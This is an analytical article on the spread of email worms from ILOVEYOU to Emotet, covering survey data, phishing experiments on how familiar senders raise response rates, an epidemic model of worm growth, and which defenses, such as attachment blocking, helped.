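The antivirus company Symantec also commissioned a poll, and the press release exaggerated the result. In Ipsos' *American Corporations Hit Hard by Too Much Love* (2000), 26 percent of people with internet access at work said the worm had reached their company. Of those, 47 percent reported damage and another 9 percent reported a shutdown. The release said that nearly half of all connected workplaces "got sick". The correct share with damage or a shutdown is 56 percent of 26 percent, or about 15 percent.

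Estimates of the outbreak's cost depend heavily on which losses they include. Army units reported 2,258 infected workstations, 12,010 lost hours and a cost of $79,200. That is $35 per workstation, about a third of ICSA.net's figure, but only $6.59 per lost hour, which cannot have covered the wages of the people involved.

The worm affected at least several hundred thousand computers and probably infected a few million, and many organizations lost days of work. Estimates of the total cost in dollars are not very reliable.

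### Filters and variants

The quickest defense was to discard messages by subject line, as administrators had done with Melissa. The House of Representatives set its server to scan subject lines every 15 minutes and reject matching messages. CERT/CC published such rules for the common mail programs, again warning that messages with a new subject line would get past them.

Versions with new subject lines appeared that same day. The worm was a plain script, so every recipient also had its source code and could edit it without much skill. By Thursday night there was a version with the subject "fwd: Joke", and another was disguised as an order confirmation for a Mother's Day gift. The Defense Department's task force had counted at least 14 versions by the weekend. Each new subject line got past the existing filters and caused more disruption. Some versions were also more harmful. The Mother's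 Day version overwrote settings and command files instead of the pictures that the original overwrote, and one with the subject "VIRUS ALERT!!!" could reportedly overwrite files that the system needed to run.

GAO found that the same filters at some agencies also blocked alerts and instructions about the outbreak because those messages mentioned the worm by name.

Filters that ignored a message's wording worked better. Fort Bragg in North Carolina limited messages to seven kilobytes, which allowed a short note but not the worm. The State Department blocked all attachments. Both measures would have stopped most variants, but they also stopped ordinary documents. GAO suggested watching for large numbers of similar messages, since a single infected message is hard to spot but a hundred of the same form arriving at once should set off an alarm.

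Removing the worm required new antivirus files, which everyone wanted at once. The Department of Agriculture could not get its update until after 1 p.m., partly because it was competing with the vendor's other customers worldwide. Parts of the Treasury had to install theirs by hand.

### Agencies where few people opened it

The Department of Commerce, the Department of Justice and the Treasury's Bureau of Public Debt received many copies of the worm, but few users ran the attachment. GAO's testimony attributes this to effective awareness programs, which had made users suspicious of unexpected and unusual messages.

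This is weak evidence that training helps. GAO gave no opening rates for these agencies or for comparable agencies without such programs. The three may also have differed from the rest in their software or in how early they heard about the worm. Plausible explanations after the fact can also be wrong. Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas, attributed its low number of infections partly to soldiers starting work late on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays because of physical training, but the outbreak began on a Thursday.

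Warnings on May 4 had mixed results. Security guards met Energy Department employees at the doors in Washington and told them not to open the message, but the worm got in anyway. At the Department of Education, the email system went up and down all day as workers opened more copies.

A low opening rate was not enough to protect the Department of Education, which had to turn off its email for several hours. FCW reports that 17 computers in the department's Washington office became infected and that 102 others received the message without anyone opening it. That is an opening rate of about 14 percent, or less if GCN is right that hundreds of employees received it. Yet the department's chief information officer found 10,000 copies waiting for people whose last names began with A or B, and estimated that the shutdown had stopped another 100,000 to 200,000 from going out.

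### Why nobody went to prison

Philippine police raided an apartment in Manila on May 8 and arrested the boyfriend of Onel de Guzman's sister, but soon released him for lack of evidence. They faced a larger problem because the Philippines had no law against hacking or releasing a virus. In the United States, the worm's author could have faced up to five years in prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

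The authorities tried to charge de Guzman under a law written mainly for credit card fraud, and with malicious mischief, a property damage offense. In June 2000, President Joseph Estrada signed the Electronic Commerce Act, which made hacking and spreading computer viruses crimes, but it did not apply to anything de Guzman had done in May. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in August because the evidence did not fit them.

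## How much a familiar sender matters, and when a worm grows

Bellovin and other observers credited the early worms' success to the familiar sender, but none could say how well the same message would have worked from a stranger. In April 2005, four researchers at Indiana University measured the difference using phishing, which is sending messages that impersonate a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or a click.

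### The Indiana experiment

For *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) first collected data on friendships from the public pages of social networking sites. With only basic web scripting, they built a database of tens of thousands of relationships. They matched the names against the university's address book to confirm that every target was a student, and chose students aged 18 to 24.

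The researchers sent 487 students an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group of 94 received the same email from an invented person with a university address. Both emails linked to a website that asked for the student's university username and password, although the site's address plainly did not belong to the university. The researchers checked each password through the university's login service without storing it, and counted an attack as successful only if the password was valid.

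| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Gave a valid password | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 | 72% | 68–76% |
| Unknown person at the university | 94 | 15 | 16% | 9–23% |

The friend's name made students about 4.5 times as likely to give up their password. Even at the closest ends of the two intervals, 68 and 23 percent, one rate is about three times the other, so chance cannot explain much of the gap.

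All the emails arrived within three minutes, and 70 percent of the successful logins came in the first 12 hours. A worm whose victims responded this quickly would have sent most of its second round of emails before the next working day. After each login, the site showed a false message about an overloaded server and asked the student to try again later. Some students entered their password more than 80 times.

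The contrast was sharpest among science students. None of the 17 in the control group gave a password, while 77 of the 96 who got the email from an apparent friend did. The zero may owe something to the small sample. If science students were as susceptible as the control group as a whole, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of 17 would respond. The 77 of 96 is firmer evidence, and it suggests that a scientific education gave little protection against an email that seemed to come from a friend. Students of computing and related subjects did better, but 36 percent still responded to the apparent friend.

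The sample was limited to young students at one university. The researchers chose students who had made a lot of usable information about themselves public, because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students. The control group was small, and its invented sender had a university address. The researchers suspected that the address had earned some trust and raised the 16 percent figure. If so, the gap between a friend and a complete outsider would be even wider.

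In a third version of the experiment, the researchers meant to send students a message that a friend seemed to be forwarding from a group of friends. Because of a coding error, each student instead received a message that he or she had supposedly written to somebody else. Some recipients took it for an email virus, but 139 of 260, or 53 percent, still gave their passwords.

The students did not know they were in a study, so they behaved as they would have in a real attack. Afterwards the researchers opened a blog for comments, which drew 440 posts in three days. Nobody who posted admitted falling for the email, and many insisted they never would. If victims are that reluctant to admit it, surveys such as Pew's on ILOVEYOU may underestimate how many people opened the file.

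The published version of *Social Phishing* compares the method to ILOVEYOU, which also exploited people's social contacts. In both cases, the recipient sees a familiar name. But the Indiana researchers forged the friend's name, and they thought digitally signed email would have alerted many students. ILOVEYOU used the friend's real account, so an ordinary check on the sender would not have helped. Some of the students whose names the researchers had used heard about the emails from recipients and concluded that a virus had infected their own computers.

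### Colonels and party photos

An attacker can also succeed without using a friend's name. In spring 2004, the US Military Academy at West Point sent 512 randomly chosen cadets an email from a Colonel Robert Melville, which said there was a problem with their grade report and told them to click a link to check it. Aaron Ferguson, who designed the test, explains in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* that the cadets had good reason to doubt the email, because the academy's directory listed no such colonel and his office was supposedly on the seventh floor of a building that had no seventh floor. Eighty percent of the cadets clicked the link, including 90 percent of the first-year cadets, who had received four hours of lessons on computer security. One cadet was suspicious of the email but trusted it because it came from a colonel.

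The Indiana researchers called this result consistent with their own, but the two tests measured different acts. A click commits the recipient to much less than a password does. The email also arrived three weeks before the end of the semester, when cadets were worried about grades. (The Indiana paper and Route Fifty's *Education is best defense for targeted phishing, CISOs say* (2005) give the sample as 400 cadets, perhaps by confusion with the number who clicked. IT World Canada's *Human error ranked top security worry* has the correct 512.)

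West Point repeated the exercise with almost the whole student body in September 2004 and November 2005, and smaller shares of cadets fell for it. In *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness*, Dodge and Ferguson attribute the high first result to the small sample. That is unlikely, since a random sample of 512 has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The first test's end-of-semester timing is a better explanation. Most of the cadets who failed the later tests said they found the emails odd but responded anyway.

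Both later rounds included an email that asked cadets to download and run a program, which is the act a worm depends on. Technical problems spoiled that part of the test both times.

Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, tested messages from a stranger who, unlike an unfamiliar colonel, had no authority. In January 2014 they sent 1,255 people, nearly all of them German university students, a link to supposed photos from a New Year's Eve party. Of the 975 who received it by email, 20 percent clicked, compared with 42.5 percent of the 280 who received it on Facebook. The researchers had recruited the two groups separately, so the difference may not be entirely due to Facebook.

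The researchers then asked participants why they had or hadn't clicked. Of the 117 who explained a click, 34 percent cited curiosity, the most common reason, and 16 percent thought they knew, or might know, the sender. The researchers had combined the most common German first names and surnames to create the senders' names, and one student assumed that "Sabrina" was a friend with that name. Of the 502 who explained why they hadn't clicked, half mentioned that they didn't know the sender.

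An earlier experiment by the same group, in summer 2013, had a much higher email click rate of 56 percent. That message greeted each recipient by first name, and Benenson and colleagues suspect that this made the difference. It may have, but the season, the party and the participants also differed.

### How typical the Indiana result is

*A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, pooled the results of 48 papers. Comparisons within a single experiment, which are the more reliable kind, showed that adapting a message to its recipients raised the success rate by a factor of about 1.5. Averaged across experiments, messages from strangers succeeded 36 percent of the time and messages from apparently trustworthy senders only 20 percent. This seems to contradict the Indiana result, but the experiments differed in their populations, their stories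 and what they asked people to do, so the averages are weak evidence about the effect of the sender.

The choice of story made a larger difference, a factor of 5.9 on average. This figure is somewhat inflated, because it is always the more successful story's rate divided by the less successful one's. Still, it fits the West Point result, where a well-chosen, well-timed story worked without a familiar sender.

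Recent figures from workplaces are much lower than those from students in 2005. Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues (2025), in *Different Seas, Different Phishes*, analyzed 68,742 simulated phishing emails that a commercial provider had sent to employees of 36 organizations, mostly in German-speaking countries. Nine percent of recipients clicked the link. The rate was 7 percent for generic emails and 10 percent for tailored ones, some of which appeared to come from the organization's own IT or personnel department. If each campaign counts equally, the rates are 7 percent for generic emails and 18 percent for tailored ones. Where the website asked for data, 2 percent of all recipients supplied it. These figures don't refute the Indiana result, which concerned messages that appeared to come from friends.

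ILOVEYOU fooled a smaller share of recipients than the emails forged to look like they came from friends in the Indiana study. Only about a quarter of the recipients in Pew's survey opened the file, although most of the messages came from people they knew. Unlike the Indiana students, many recipients had already heard warnings or had several identical love letters in their inbox. A familiar sender can multiply the response several times, but the Indiana study's 72 percent is close to the top of the range.

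### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an outbreak with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections each infection causes. An outbreak grows only while R is above 1. For a mass-mailer, R is the product of four factors:

R = k × s × d × p

- k is the number of new recipients each infected machine writes to.
- s is the share of those recipients whose machines can run the worm.
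- d is the share of messages that get past filters and reach an inbox.
- p is the opening rate, the share of recipients who do what the worm needs, such as running the attachment.

Suppose that k is 50, which was Melissa's limit for each address list, and that s is 0.6. Each infection then targets 50 × 0.6 = 30 people whose machines could run the worm. With the two Indiana rates as values of p, R comes out as follows:

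| | p = 16% (stranger) | p = 72% (friend) |
|---|---|---|
| All messages delivered (d = 1) | 4.8 | 21.6 |
| Filters stop 95% (d = 0.05) | 0.24 | 1.08 |

Without filters, both worms grow rapidly. After five rounds, the worm sent by a stranger would cause about 2,500 new infections and the one sent by a friend about 4.7 million, if enough new recipients remained. With filters, the stranger's worm dies out almost at once, while the friend's still grows but takes nine rounds to double. To bring R down to 1, filters would have to stop 79 percent of the stranger's messages but more than 95 percent of the friend's.

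These inputs are illustrative. Nobody measured k or s for this example, and typing a password differs from opening a file. Opening a file may feel less risky than typing a password, especially if the file looks like a document, but running an obvious program may feel riskier. In the pooled experiments, 21 percent of recipients gave a password but only 2 percent ran a program. At 2 percent with full delivery, R is 0.6 and the worm dies out.

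That 2 percent is doubtful. Sommestad and Karlzén break down eight of the ten measurements behind it, and the rates they give are between 5 and 9 percent, which cannot average out to 2. At those rates, R would be between 1.5 and 2.7 and the worm would spread. In this example, growth begins at an opening rate of 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent, so estimates of how many people will run a program are too uncertain to show whether the worm would spread or die out. With ILOVEYOU's opening rate of about a quarter, R would be about 7.5.

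Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves R, but some are much easier to change than others. Anything that makes the message more convincing, such as a friend's name or AI-written text, raises p. Training is supposed to lower p, and Sommestad and Karlzén estimate that it cuts the success rate to 0.4 times its previous level, but their confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.3, which includes no effect. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran an eight-month randomized experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization and found that the usual kinds of training offered limited value. A filter that stops 95 percent of messages divides R by 20, a reduction no training program has come close to.

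R also doesn't measure how fast a worm spreads, which depends on how soon people read their mail. *Email Virus Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, by Zou, Towsley and Gong, models the spread using how often people check their mail and how likely they are to open an attachment. In later work, Zou and colleagues showed that several simpler epidemic models greatly overestimate how fast a worm spreads over a network of contacts.

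The word "new" in the definition of k also matters, because address lists overlap. In a company with a shared directory of 5,000 people, the second machine to run ILOVEYOU emailed the same 5,000 as the first. That doubled the load on the mail server but reached hardly anyone new. A worm can therefore overwhelm an organization's servers even when R inside the organization has fallen well below 1 and only outside addresses keep the outbreak going.

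### Why the average address book misleads

In the formula, every infection reaches the average number of people. Real address books vary greatly in size, which changes how outbreaks behave.

If 95 of 100 people have 10 addresses each and the other five have 1,000 each, the average is 59.5. With s = 0.6, full delivery and an opening rate of 16 percent, the formula gives R = 5.7, but growth isn't certain. An infection on one of the 95 ordinary machines causes only 0.96 new infections on average, while one on the other five causes 96. A worm that starts with an ordinary user may well die out before it reaches any of the five, but if it reaches one, the outbreak takes off. Protecting just those five people would bring R below 1.

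In practice a worm tends to reach people with large address books early, because they are also in many other people's address books. If each person's chance of receiving a copy were proportional to the size of their address book, the five such people in this example would receive 84 percent of all copies.

Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, found this pattern in real address books. They studied 16,881 users of a large university computer system who had read their email in the previous 90 days, and found address books for only 4,581 of them. Counting only addresses within the system, those books had an average of 12.45 entries, or 3.38 per user across all 16,881. Users with large address books tended to appear in many other users' address books (correlation 0.53).

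Newman and his coauthors then calculated how far a worm could spread in the worst case, where it wrote to every address and every recipient ran it. An outbreak could reach about 54 percent of the users. Protecting users at random, which is roughly what ordinary antivirus software does, reduced that share only slowly. Protecting the users with the largest address books first shrank the possible outbreak rapidly, and it became negligible once about 10 percent of users were protected.

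*Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* (Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt, 2002) used a record of actual messages, 112 days of logs from the mail server at Kiel University in Germany. It linked two addresses if one had written to the other. The network had 59,912 addresses, 5,165 of which were student accounts. The average address had 2.88 contacts, but this is an undercount, because the logs included only a small part of the mail that outsiders sent and received. Student accounts, for which the logs were complete, averaged 14.86 contacts.

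The number of addresses with k contacts fell roughly in proportion to k^−1.81, up to a cutoff at very high values of k. Under this power law, addresses with twice as many contacts are about 3.5 times as rare. This decline is slow enough that a few addresses have an enormous number of contacts. In idealized networks of this type, the infection rate a worm needs to persist is very low or even zero. Ebel and colleagues concluded that protecting random users would achieve little until almost everybody was protected, while protecting the best-connected addresses would suppress outbreaks effectively.

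### Protecting the best-connected people

Two years later, *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2004), by Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, compared the university address books with four months of complete email traffic in a large corporate department. Defenders would have to protect the best-connected 10 percent of users to stop a worm from spreading through the address books, and about 87 percent to stop one from spreading along the links in the email traffic. The researchers thought even 10 percent was probably too many to protect in practice.

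Neither of these two networks followed a power law, unlike the one at Kiel. The difference may come from the data, because a university mail server exchanging messages with tens of thousands of outside addresses records a very different network from that of a single department. In a department where most people regularly write to one another, protecting a few well-connected people leaves a worm many other routes. All three studies found that some users have far more contacts than others, but they differ on whether those users are few enough, and important enough, for protecting them to be sufficient.

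The 10 percent figure could be too high or too low. It is based on every recipient running the worm, so fewer people would need protection at realistic opening rates. But it could be too low because the data left out every contact outside the university. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense* adds that the data also left out mailing lists, which can greatly increase the number of links, and that most email worms use every address they find on a computer, not only those in the address book.

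Any defense that relies on knowing the network has a weakness, because a worm's author decides where the worm looks for addresses. ILOVEYOU took its targets from address books, while Klez, a later mass-mailer, spread over links more like those in email traffic. If defenders protected the people with the largest address books, the next author could write a worm that searches elsewhere on the machine.

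Balthrop and colleagues therefore preferred throttling, a defense that works on any network. It limits how many new connections a computer can make in a given time. Their example was Nimda, a worm that tried to infect about 400 web servers a second. Normal use rarely involves more than one new server a second, so a limit of one per second would have slowed Nimda by a factor of 400 without troubling ordinary users. A spread that took a day would have taken more than a year. The email equivalent would be a limit on how many new addresses a machine can write to in an hour. People would still have opened ILOVEYOU, but administrators would have had time to install a filter before most of the copies went out.

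## The mass-mailers of 2001 to 2004, and why they faded

On February 11, 2001, nine months after ILOVEYOU, a 20-year-old Dutchman named Jan de Wit downloaded a toolkit called the Vbs Worm Generator and made a worm with it in a few hours. The attachment, AnnaKournikova.jpg.vbs, was disguised as a photograph of the tennis player. Opening it mailed the worm to everyone in the victim's Outlook address book. The lure was new, but the method was the same as ILOVEYOU's, including the double extension. According to Pinsent Masons' *Confession by author of Anna Kournikova virus*, de Wit said he had released the worm to test a claim that email users had learned nothing from ILOVEYOU.

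Many people opened the Kournikova worm. Bekker (2001), in *Kournikova Worm February's Top Virus*, quotes a Sophos consultant who said it had fooled hundreds of thousands of people, and says it made up 38.2 percent of the virus reports Sophos received in February. But nobody counted the recipients who deleted it unopened, so de Wit's test could not show whether people had become more careful since May.

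The outbreak showed that many users had not updated their computers. Microsoft had released an Outlook update eight months earlier that would have prevented the infections, as Computerworld's *Virus proves systems still vulnerable* pointed out. The advisory that CERT/CC issued on February 12 listed only one affected group, Outlook users who had not installed the available updates.

### From Sircam to Mydoom

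Later authors replaced most of ILOVEYOU's method but still relied on deceiving the recipient.

| Worm | Lure | Where it found addresses | Sender shown | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova, February 2001 | Photo of a tennis star | Outlook address book | The victim | Nobody |
| Sircam, July 2001 | A document the sender wants advice on | Windows address books, saved web pages | Usually the victim | Nobody known |
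| Klez, from October 2001 | Varied, including a fake cure for Klez | Address books and other files | Forged in later versions | Nobody known |
| Sobig.F, August 2003 | "Thank you!" or "Re: Details" | Address books, saved web pages, mail and text files | Forged | Probably spammers |
| Mydoom, January 2004 | A notice of undelivered mail | Address books and other files | Forged | Probably spammers |

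Sircam attached itself to a document from the victim's folders and emailed both. One of its messages, "This is the file with the information you ask for", was very close to Melissa's. When the recipient opened the attachment, the document appeared on the screen while the worm infected the computer in the background. CERT/CC (2001) considered the leaked documents an extremely serious harm, because nobody can take back a file once strangers have it.

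Sircam also had its own mail engine, code that delivers messages to a mail server without using the victim's mail program. It took addresses from saved web pages, so it sent itself to people the victim had never met. McCullagh (2001), in *FBI hit with Sircam virus that distributes files on your HD*, complained that the public feedback addresses at Wired News had received about 150 megabytes of mail in under two days, most of it from Sircam. CERT/CC had reports from more than 300 sites by July 25, but that count doesn't measure the worm's share of email traffic.

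Klez used both an exploit and social engineering. A flaw in Internet Explorer, which Outlook used to display formatted messages, could let the attachment run as soon as the message appeared. On computers without the flaw, the recipient still had to open the attachment. Nobody counted the two kinds of infection separately, so Klez's success is weak evidence of how easily people were fooled. The security company TruSecure estimated that Klez sent up to 100 million emails and infected 12 percent of corporations, according to The Register (2003).

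Later versions of Klez also put somebody else's address in the "From" line. Someone who received ILOVEYOU could call the sender to say that their computer was infected, but someone who did the same after receiving one of these Klez emails would reach the wrong person.

Sobig.F had a weaker lure than any of these, a few words such as "Your details" from an address that might mean nothing to the recipient. But each infected computer sent hundreds of messages, and in the formula for R, a large *k* can compensate for a small *p*. MessageLabs, a company that filtered its customers' email, found Sobig.F in one of every 17 messages at the peak, or about 6 percent. ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo* (2003) reports that Central Command, another security company, put the peak at nearly 73 percent of all email. Estimates differ so much between companies that it is unsafe to compare one company's figure for one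 worm with another company's figure for a different worm.

Mydoom beat the record five months later, when MessageLabs found it in one message in 12, according to eWeek's *MyDoom e-mail worm spreading quickly*. It posed as an error message from a mail system, and Pinsent Masons' *MyDoom is fastest spreading virus ever* adds that the attachment had the icon of a text file. The lure worked without seeming to come from a friend, because someone who is told that an email has failed has an ordinary reason to open the attachment and find out which one. Sobig.F may also have prepared people for it, because it forged sender addresses, and a flood of genuine error notices went to people who had sent nothing.

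The motive had changed as well. De Wit was sentenced to 150 hours of community service, although his town's mayor said he would interview De Wit for a municipal computer job. By contrast, versions of Sobig before Sobig.F had installed software that let spammers send mail through it, and Sobig.F was programmed to fetch more code from 20 addresses. Mydoom opened a back door on each computer it infected. IT Pro's *Fastest-spreading email worm 'MyDoom' turns five* (2009) calls it one of the first fast-spreading email viruses to create a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely and can use to send spam. According to Out-Law (2004), most of the viruses MessageLabs intercepted in the first half of 2004 could help distribute spam.

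### What each defense removed

Microsoft released its Outlook Email Security Update on June 8, 2000, five weeks after ILOVEYOU. It made three main changes:

- Outlook refused to open attachments of types that can run as programs, so the user no longer had to decide whether they were safe.
- Outlook asked the user before letting another program read the address book or send mail, with "No" as the default answer. Microsoft called this the Object Model Guard.
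- Outlook switched off most scripts inside messages.

The first change works against any mass-mailer that arrives as a blocked file type, however convincing its message. The second works only against worms that send their mail through Outlook, as ILOVEYOU did, because worms with their own mail engines don't trigger the question.

After the update, people could no longer email each other programs, and owners of handheld organizers had to answer a warning when they synchronized their contacts. Microsoft let administrators relax these rules through a mail server, but gave individual users no such option.

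According to Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*, the update also protected users of Outlook 98 and 2000 only if they downloaded it, while Outlook 2002 and 2003 had both protections switched on from the start. Outlook 97 never got the Object Model Guard. The latest versions blocked 71 types of attachment, according to the same guide.

An organization could also block these files on its mail server, which protected every user, whatever mail program they had. The University of Vermont had started doing so shortly before Sobig.F. UVM's *Action taken against Sobig.F virus* (2003) reports that the university's system detected over 40,000 infected messages on August 19, compared with about 1,200 on a typical day. Nobody who received all their email through that system became infected, even in the first hours, when the university was still waiting for its antivirus company to provide protection.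 The filter blocked attachments by file type and did not have to recognize Sobig.F, so a new subject line would not have gotten the worm past it. This is much stronger evidence than the federal agencies could offer after ILOVEYOU, because the users had no infected attachment to open.

Commercial filtering companies and mail providers did the same for customers who did not run their own servers. Worm authors could respond by putting the program in a zip archive, as later copies of Mydoom did, so filters also had to scan inside archives or detect the worm itself.

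Sender authentication, which came later, helps mail servers detect forged addresses. SPF lets the owner of an internet domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that lets the receiving server check that the signing domain sent the message and that nobody has altered it. DMARC lets a domain's owner tell other servers what to do with messages when neither check confirms the domain in the "From" line. If everyone had used these methods, they would have exposed many of the forged messages from Klez, Sobig.F and Mydoom. They would not have stopped Anna Kournikova, because it, like ILOVEYOU, used the victim's real account.

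### When the worms faded

MessageLabs' figures cover the longest period. The first two come from Naraine's *Virus-to-E-mail Ratio Grows Worse* (2002), the next two from Out-Law, those for 2005 and 2006 from Chief Marketer's *Spam Grows Up in 2006, Eyes a Big 2007* (2006), and the last from SPAMfighter (2008).

| Period | Share of emails with a virus |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.26% (1 in 380) |
| 2002 | 0.47% (1 in 212) |
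| 2003, probably the first half | 0.5% |
| First half of 2004 | just over 8% |
| 2005 | 2.76% |
| 2006 | 1.47% |
| January 2008 | 0.76% (1 in 131) |

The share of email carrying viruses fell by about nine-tenths between early 2004 and early 2008. Growth in spam explains little of this. Spam rose from 63.5 to 73.4 percent of MessageLabs' mail over that time, but viruses still fell from about 22 to about 3 per 100 non-spam messages. Sophos recorded a similar drop, from one infected email in 44 in 2005 to one in 238 in January 2007.

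The decline was uneven. At the end of 2005, the filtering company Postini recorded its largest outbreak ever, of a mass-mailer called Sober. According to Internet News' *A Sobering Report on Viruses* (2006), Postini blocked 1.2 billion copies in four weeks. MessageLabs saw only one major virus attack in 2006, in January. But in Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007), Postini reported that spam and virus attacks in 2007 had reached the highest levels in its history, and attributed much of this to botnets. Malicious email continued, but worms that spread from each victim's computer to the next had faded.

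The Outlook update cannot have ended the mass-mailers by itself, because the share of infected email rose for four years after its release. It did end one method, since no record-setting worm after Anna Kournikova depended on Outlook to send its mail. Sender authentication arrived too late to have caused most of the decline. The SPF and DKIM specifications appeared in 2006 and 2007, and DMARC in 2012.

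Blocked attachments and improved filters fit the timing of the decline better, as organizations adopted them and replaced old versions of Outlook. MessageLabs counted viruses before removing them, so its filter could not directly lower its own figures, but filters in general could reduce them by preventing infections and leaving fewer computers to send more worms.

TruSecure's estimates suggest that this was already happening in companies by 2003. ILOVEYOU had infected nearly half of corporations. In its first week, Sobig.F sent about twice as many infected messages as ILOVEYOU had. It disrupted 30 percent of smaller organizations and 15 percent of large ones, but only one in 20 of those were infected, or 1.5 percent of smaller organizations and less than 1 percent of large ones. The estimates draw on surveys and monitoring, and TruSecure put their uncertainty at 20 percent, far too little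 to explain the difference. In the same month as Sobig.F, a worm called Blaster infected about a third of organizations through a flaw in Windows, without email or a click. Companies had not become secure in general, so something about their email or how their staff treated it must have improved.

The other good explanation is that virus writers switched methods. In 2005 MessageLabs reported that they were moving from mass-mailers to more targeted Trojans sent through botnets (summarized in ClickZ's *The Deadly Duo*, 2005). Trojans are malicious programs that pose as something harmless and usually don't copy themselves. A criminal who already controls thousands of computers doesn't need each victim to forward the program, and a worm that clogs mail servers attracts attention. The timing fits well, although MessageLabs inferred the motives from the mail it intercepted.

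Filters may also have encouraged that shift by making mass mailing less profitable. *Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) reprints a 2011 illustration by the network company Cisco, in which filters block 99 percent of a million phishing messages and the rest produce eight victims. Without the filters, the same campaign would produce about 800. The effects of defenses and new criminal methods cannot be separated in the traffic figures, because each influenced the other.

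Mydoom never quite died out. Unit 42 (2019), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found it in about 1 percent of emails with malicious attachments between 2015 and mid-2019. Three-quarters of the copies in the first half of 2019 came from internet addresses in China. Some infected computers had evidently not been cleaned for years.

### What training people achieved

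The mass-mailers probably didn't fade because people had learned to refuse such attachments. In the experiments at West Point in 2004 and Indiana in 2005, shortly before the decline, most of the students who got the colonel's or the friend's email fell for it. But people might still learn if someone taught them, as GAO believed some agencies had done before ILOVEYOU.

In an early test of training in 2005, New York State sent a fake phishing email to nearly 10,000 employees and reprimanded those who clicked. Caputo and colleagues report that 15 percent began to enter personal information after the first email, and 8 percent after a second one two months later. Training may not explain the drop, because the test had no untrained group for comparison and the second email may have been less convincing.

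In 2011 Caputo and colleagues tested "embedded" training, which appears when someone clicks on a simulated phishing email. They randomly assigned 1,359 employees of an organization in the Washington area to one of four training pages or to a control group, which was told only that the email had been a test. Of those who clicked on the first email, 34 percent of the trained employees and 36 percent of the controls clicked on the second. The difference was not statistically significant, but the control group was so small that the data are also compatible with a benefit of about 10 percentage points. Many people closed the training page at once, some because they thought it was part of the attack.

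Ho and colleagues analyzed a much larger trial at UC San Diego Health, which could detect a smaller benefit. The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. For eight months in 2023, it sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month from a set of ten. In four groups, employees who clicked saw training, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with general advice or advice about that email. Those in the control group who clicked saw an error page.

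Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8 percent of the control group and 12.0 percent of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. In the researchers' statistical model, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent, with a confidence interval from 5 to 14 percent. Click rates varied far more by email, from under 2 percent for a message about resetting the recipient's Outlook password to 31 percent for one about vacation policy. Training made no visible difference to clicks on the vacation email. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

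The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw the training, and few of them studied it. Depending on the format, between 37 and 51 percent of sessions ended immediately, and employees completed only 24 percent. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Annual security courses did no better, since employees who had just taken one clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

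The trial covered one organization and counted clicks on links, so training's effect on opening attachments could differ. If the effect were the same, training would cut *p* by about an eighth. In the earlier example with ILOVEYOU's opening rate, that would lower R from 7.5 to about 6.6, while the 95 percent filter would lower it to about 0.4.

Software changes therefore did more than changes in people's behavior, at least against the mass-mailers. The Vermont result shows that blocking file types could work without any improvement in people's judgment, and training produced little improvement in the trials. The software's share of the worldwide decline is less certain, because criminals moved to botnets at the same time.

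People can still help by reporting suspicious messages. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which some employees reported phishing emails quickly enough to serve as a defense for the whole organization. Training has to achieve much less for this to work, because a few alert recipients can give administrators the information they need to block the remaining copies.

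## Spread through real conversations, web accounts and chat apps

Mail filters that block program files helped end the mass-mailers. But attackers could still reach people through someone they knew by sending a link or a Word document instead of a program, asking for access to an online account, or moving to chat apps, which a company's mail filters don't cover.

### Replies to real messages

A worm can make its message more believable by replying to an email the recipient sent. ExploreZip, first found in Israel on June 6, 1999, about ten weeks after Melissa, replied to the unread messages in a victim's inbox. Each reply read, "I have received your email and I shall send you a reply ASAP," and suggested looking at the attached "zipped docs" in the meantime. This stock text suited nearly all the recipients because they had actually written to the victim, whereas Melissa's message only pretended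 that the recipient had asked for something. The attachment was a program that showed a false error message about a damaged archive while the worm installed itself. The worm then wiped the contents of Office documents and programmers' source files.

Emotet used the same idea almost twenty years later, with much more material. It began around 2014 as a trojan that stole from bank accounts and grew into a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware for a fee. Virus Bulletin's *Emotet trojan starts stealing full emails from infected machines* (2018) describes a new component that copied whole emails through Outlook and uploaded them to the operators' server.

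By April 2019 the operators had automated the replies. According to Kryptos Logic's *Emotet scales use of stolen email content for context-aware phishing* (2019), the operators' system selected stolen emails with "RE:" in the subject line and replied to the people in the conversation. The reply quoted the earlier messages and added a malicious link or, from April 11, a document. The new text was as generic as ExploreZip's, for example "Please see attached and thanks!" Grooten (2019) points out in *New Emotet spam campaign continues to bypass email security products* that such sentences would be a suitable reply to many emails.

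Cisco Talos' *Emotet is back after summer break* (2019) describes a case involving Lisa and Erin, two aides to an American mayor. Lisa had written to Erin about advertisements for a ceremony, and Erin had replied with questions. Emotet then infected Lisa's computer, and Erin received what looked like Lisa's answer, with an infected Word document attached.

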